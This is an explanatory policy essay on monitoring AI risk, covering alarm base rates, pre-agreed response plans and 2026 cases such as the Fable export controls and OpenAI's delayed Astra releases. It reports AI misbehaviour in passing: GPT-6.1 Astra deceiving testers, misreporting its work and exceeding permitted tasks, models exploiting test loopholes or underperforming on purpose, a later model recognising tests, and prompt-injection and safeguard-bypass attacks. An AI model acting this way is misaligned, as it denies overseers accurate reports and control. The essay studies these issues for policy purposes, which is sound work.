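Trend fits have also underestimated progress, as METR's seven-month doubling time did, but recent ones have been more accurate. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues said that AI agents might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend continued, and by the late 2020s if the older one did. The 40 hours reported in November favour the earlier dates. For the next year or so, a monitor should therefore start from a recent trend and use expert judgement mainly to identify what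 might disrupt it, such as a chip shortage or a new training method.

Scoring past forecasts would show whether that advice still holds. If a monitor publishes an 80% range every quarter, about eight of its first ten ranges should contain the outcome. If only four do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because independent forecasts with correct ranges would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The monitor should then widen its ranges and, if most of the misses fall on the same side, revise its trend estimate as well.

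## Acting on the findings

The monitor in the hospital example set its warning level at 25% so that hospitals would have six months to repair their networks. Hospitals can make these repairs without any action by the developer. Customers, insurers, courts and officials can also act on a monitor's findings, and a developer can do so voluntarily.

### How information changes conduct

Publishing results lets people compare developers and embarrasses those that do badly. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety. Publication probably works better for faults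 such as exploiting loopholes than for dangerous capabilities, because a high score on a hacking test may attract customers.

Buyers can use the same figures. Attackers who hid instructions in the text a model was reading took control of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%. A clinic that wants a model to read patients' emails has a good reason to avoid Nemotron. Governments can move large sums by choosing which models to buy, but they don't always base those choices on test results. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the dispute was about contract terms, because Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

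Defenders need more detailed warnings than the public does, but those details could also help attackers. A monitor should therefore warn hospitals and their software suppliers privately before reporting publicly. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it supplied its Mythos 5 model only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Insurers can adjust their prices in response to a warning. A hospital with a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $50 million has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If a new model doubles that chance, and repairs bring it back to 1%, an insurer could charge a hospital that made the repairs $500,000 a year less than one that didn't. New dangers are hard to price, though, because insurers set prices from past claims and there are none yet.

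A company's liability for harm depends on what it knew about the risk. A test in American negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and could prevent a $100 million loss. If the probability of that loss is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer could defend leaving the safeguard out. If a published finding puts the probability at 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, and leaving it out becomes much harder to defend. But courts usually act after the harm, and the worst catastrophes would cost more than any company could pay.

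Developers can also promise what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability level. Finally, a government may hold powers that it rarely uses. A company that knows officials could block its product has a reason to cooperate with their voluntary requests.

### A plan made before the result

A bad result leaves officials little time to decide who should do what, and by then everyone involved has an interest in how they read the result. A plan written beforehand avoids some of this. For the simulated hospital attack, it might look like this:

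| Finding | Who confirms it | Who hears | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of attacks succeed | The same testers, on fresh tasks | The developer | Test monthly instead of quarterly | Two weeks |
| 25% succeed | A second evaluator with its own tools, testing older models for comparison | Hospitals, their software suppliers and insurers | Repair the networks | Ten days to confirm, six months to repair |
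| The rate climbs by more than 3 points a month | The second evaluator | Health officials and the developer | Isolate critical machines, and ask the developer to delay wider release | One week |
| 60% succeed | Both evaluators | Ministers and legislators | Start emergency measures, and decide whether to use existing legal powers | 48 hours |

The original calculation didn't allow time for confirmation. At 3 points a month, ten days allows a rise of about one point, so the warning level should be 24%. A month of argument would require lowering it to 22%.

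The plan also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the second evaluator has not finished after ten days, the simplest rule is to treat the finding as confirmed. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the response can prevent it by delaying the evaluation. Someone must also have the authority to withdraw a warning that turns out to be wrong. The developer should agree in advance to what officials may tell hospitals, so that negotiations over confidentiality don't continue past the ten days.

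### How many alarms are true

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 new models (5%) cross a danger threshold. A test catches 90% of these models, but also flags 10% of the models that have not crossed the threshold. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches 60%, perhaps because some models deliberately underperform or the testers' tools are poor.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
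| Dangerous models flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless models cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 45 / 140 = 32% | 30 / 125 = 24% |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 5 / 860 = 0.6% | 20 / 875 = 2.3% |

Even with the better test, only about a third of alarms are true, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. With the weaker test, a cleared model is four times as likely to be dangerous, but the number of alarms drops only from 140 to 125, so a monitor would have trouble noticing the difference from its own records.

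A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates as the first, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 true alarms and fewer than 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 81% of confirmed alarms would be true. But if both evaluators use the same faulty tasks, the second might repeat 60 of the false alarms, and only about 40% of confirmed alarms would be true. The second evaluator should therefore write its own tasks and use its own tools.

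Requiring two positive results also raises the number of dangerous models missed from five to between nine and ten. If the second test doesn't confirm an alarm, the model should get a third test rather than be cleared.

With 95 false alarms for every 45 true ones, it is worth responding to an unconfirmed alarm if the harm prevented by responding to a true alarm is more than about 2.1 times the loss from responding to a false one. Testing a hospital's backups easily meets that condition, but withdrawing a product that millions of people use may not.

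A safety margin reduces the number of dangerous models that tests miss but increases false alarms. If a lower warning level raised the weaker test's catch rate from 60% to 90% but doubled its false alarm rate to 20%, the share of cleared models that are dangerous would fall from 2.3% to 0.7%, but only 19% of alarms would be true. The margin is worth having if the first response to an alarm imposes little burden, which is another reason to start with closer testing and private warnings.

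All these figures depend on how common dangerous models are. If half of new models crossed the threshold, 90% of the models the better test flagged would be dangerous, but so would 10% of the models it cleared. As models improve and more of them cross the threshold, a clearance from an unchanged test becomes less reassuring.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The American government had no plan of this kind when it acted on a finding about a released model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

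On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public had been without Fable for 18 days when the government lifted the controls.

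During that time, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In terms of the table above, when every model produces the flagged result, the test flags 100% of dangerous models and 100% of harmless ones. If 5% of models are dangerous, a flagged model still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Comparing the new model with older ones would have quickly shown this before 12 June.

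Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its side. Officials may have worried less about those particular vulnerabilities than about what else the bypass could allow. But Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the response was "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

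The government did have expert testers. Transformer reports that CAISI's head was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. The evaluations apparently had little influence on a decision that came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new ones blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but they also blocked more harmless programming requests.

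The legal basis for the directive was probably a 2018 export control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Just Security adds that without wider safety rules, the department may have only one-off private orders to work with.

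A developer can therefore face a sudden shutdown even though no law sets a safety standard for its model. Without a standard, the use of this power was harder to predict, and Anthropic had no clear requirement it could show it had met. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

It has also proposed a common scale for bypasses of this kind, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers four things: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic described the method as relatively simple. Officials would still have to decide how much weight to give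 each score, which they could do before the next finding.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Thirteen days after the order to Anthropic, the White House got a similar result from OpenAI with a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the arrangement voluntary.

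The delay lasted about two weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) relays an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. These reports could both be true, because officials may have run tests without basing the approval on the results. The public can't tell whether they based it on the results, because nobody stated beforehand which result would clear the model.

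OpenAI cooperated with the request although no law required it to, but it had just watched the government shut down a rival's product, so its cooperation is poor evidence that developers would respond to test results alone. British officials, who have no comparable power over American companies, were less successful. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give the UK AI Security Institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

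### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is how a capability threshold should work, because the response fitted the danger and customers could still use the model for everything else. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and chose the response, and it could change any of them.

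Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Many of these faults concern what the model usually does, so a test of its capabilities alone might have cleared it.

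A developer will evidently accept a delay of weeks when its own tests go badly. OpenAI scrapped a release during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the announcement. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

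Outsiders can't easily check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety document, notes that the new model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

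The argument for the change is serious. If Anthropic paused and an equally advanced but less careful rival didn't, the dangerous capability would arrive at about the same time, and Anthropic would have less influence over how people used it. But under the new condition, the promise to pause no longer applies when competition is closest. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is ahead, neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both did. Better measurement doesn't change the incentives that weaken a voluntary threshold in this situation, but a binding agreement or a law might.

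### Four views of whether monitoring is enough

People who think monitoring is sufficient can point out that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back in September although no law required it to. They can also argue that when dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false, so a system that stopped every flagged release would mostly stop harmless ones. Fable's users lost access for 18 days over a finding weaker models could reproduce. If officials had instead told software companies about the bypass and the flaws it revealed, the companies could have fixed the flaws while customers kept using the model.

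The Trump administration prefers something close to this, but with too little information for an approach that relies on it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor companies' compliance with the September accord.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) sees monitoring as a way for the government to prepare in case slowing AI becomes necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harms. Above the IFP's thresholds for automated AI research, the incentives would move companies' resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

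The recommendations are meant to cost little, or to be useful anyway, if the danger never appears. They are also meant to avoid penalising cautious companies and creating a regulator that others could misuse. Another reason given for preparing is that a government that waits for a public backlash may choose a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish their progress in automating research but would not legally require it, which looks too weak for the plan's purpose. They reserve compulsory public disclosure mainly for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections, and the values that companies train models to follow. A company close to the level that triggers a slowdown would have the strongest reason to stop publishing its progress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill they discuss, would partly close this gap by requiring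 reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

*The Closing Window* argues that monitoring achieves little if a government has lost the ability to act on it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. By the time a warning arrives after training, the easier ways to contain the model have already failed.

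Better methods make the problem worse by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The paper cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With the same chips and training time, a model that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years at the low estimate and 25 at the high one. The paper would still make reporting compulsory, alongside measures that keep restraint possible, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated in few places. It also expresses doubt that anyone can define the dangerous level in advance, which directly challenges the IFP's thresholds and the hospital plan above.

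Critics on the other side fear that monitoring will turn into regulation. The release of GPT-5.6 supports this fear, since a voluntary preview became a launch that waited for White House approval. These critics also worry about who writes the standards. Kahn quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means promoting fear to win rules that suit the company. The companies now drafting the scale for safeguard bypasses are mostly very large. Compliance costs can also favour large companies, because a $5 million testing programme takes 0.025% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Exempting smaller developers, as California does for most of its duties, reduces this problem, but it would return if officials began to expect the same tests from everyone.

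### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how much time there would be between a reliable warning and irreversible harm. Hospitals, for example, can repair their networks in time only if the success rate of attacks climbs slowly. If anyone can download a model with the same ability, officials can't withdraw it while the hospitals catch up. A monitor can collect evidence on this by recording how fast dangerous capabilities grow, how long defenders actually take to respond, and how many months pass before open models match closed ones. A short interval between warning and harm would favour *The Closing Window*, while a long one would favour lighter approaches.

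The four views also assume different things about developers. In 2026 OpenAI gave up weeks of sales after bad results, while Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have cost it much more. None of the year's decisions shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead for good. Records of unreleased models would be better evidence, because they would show how often a company found a serious problem and continued anyway.

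Test accuracy matters whichever view one holds. A monitor can estimate its catch rate by slipping in models of known ability, including some trained to underperform. If the tests catch 90%, warnings and confirmation can provide much of the protection. If they catch 60%, anyone who relies on a clearance needs a wide margin or some protection that doesn't depend on the test.

The Fable case can support either the view that officials shouldn't have the power to withdraw a model or the view that a statute should make them give reasons and compare the model with others first. The next order to withdraw a model will be informative if the government publishes its evidence. To test whether regulation favours large firms, researchers can already start measuring compliance costs and counting new developers under California's law, which has been in force since January 2026.
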